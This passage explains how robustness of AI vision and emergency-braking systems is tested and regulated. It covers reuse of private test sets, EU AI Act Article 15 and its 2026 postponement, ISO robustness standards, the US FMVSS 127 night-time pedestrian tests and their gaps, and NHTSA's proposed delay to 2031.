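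Even the private part of a test suite becomes less reliable if developers see their scores on it too often. If 20 versions of an app were each 95% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 97% on 456 photographs by luck. Versions tested on the same photographs make some of the same errors, so the effect is smaller, but the developer should still choose a version using the public part and test only that one on the private part. Replacing some of the private photographs every year also helps.

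### General duties in the EU AI Act and ISO standards

Some rules on robustness specify the test, while others impose a general duty to make a system robust and leave the test to the developer. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is of the second kind. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and requires providers to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a light level or a number of test items.

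The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

A label reader is not obviously high-risk, because reading labels isn't one of the uses in Annex III. The duty would probably apply only if the app counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and whether it does depends on what the developer says the app is for. Most of the Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to the group of products that includes cars.

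Technical standards may eventually specify the details. The amended Act requires the European Commission to request standards without undue delay, and a company that follows the official ones can presume it complies.

International standards on robustness mostly describe methods, and none of the three discussed here sets a pass mark for dark or blurred images. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network behaves properly over a range of inputs. For driving, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that can't see a pedestrian against low sun. The manufacturer is expected to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including unknown ones, and to justify its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

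### A specified test for braking at night

The US braking standard is much more concrete. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives these pedestrian tests:

| Test dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, in line with the middle of the car | 10 to 60 km/h | day, and night with low and high beams |
| Adult standing in the road | 10 to 55 km/h | day, and night with low and high beams |
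| Adult walking along the road | 10 to 65 km/h | day, and night with low and high beams |
| Adult crossing from the right, nearer the edge of the car | 10 to 60 km/h | day |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10 to 60 km/h | day |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | day |

The car must not touch the dummy. At night, the track can have no more than 0.2 lux of light from other sources, a fifth of the limit in the insurers' test. The tester may choose any speed in the range, so a manufacturer can't tune the system to two or three published speeds.

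Even so, the standard leaves out many combinations. It doesn't include a child at night, and it tests braking behind another car only by day. Testers use dry roads and clean sensors, and they avoid rain, fog, smoke and driving towards a low sun. A car could pass every test and still fail in glare or fog, where NHTSA is investigating how Teslas perform.

The standard also requires the system to continuously detect malfunctions, including poor performance caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver. But it includes no test procedure for this, so it doesn't specify how much mud on the camera should trigger the warning or how quickly the warning should appear.

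A specified test makes it easier to compare cars and to tell whether a manufacturer has broken the rule. A general duty can cover conditions that nobody thought to put in a test, but a manufacturer and a regulator can disagree about whether a car satisfies it. Using both makes sense, as long as passing the specified test doesn't count as proof that the system works in fog.

Manufacturers also have more reason to fight a requirement they can clearly fail. The current automatic emergency braking rule applies to most new cars from 1 September 2029. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA proposed on 24 November to delay this to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The extension is still only a proposal, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation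 Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final.

NHTSA is also asking for comments on technical changes, so the tests could change. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, carmakers sued in early 2025 to block the standard, arguing that it was practically impossible to meet with available technology, and the case is still pending. Their best-known objection concerns stopping behind other vehicles from up to 100 km/h, which the standard tests only in daylight.
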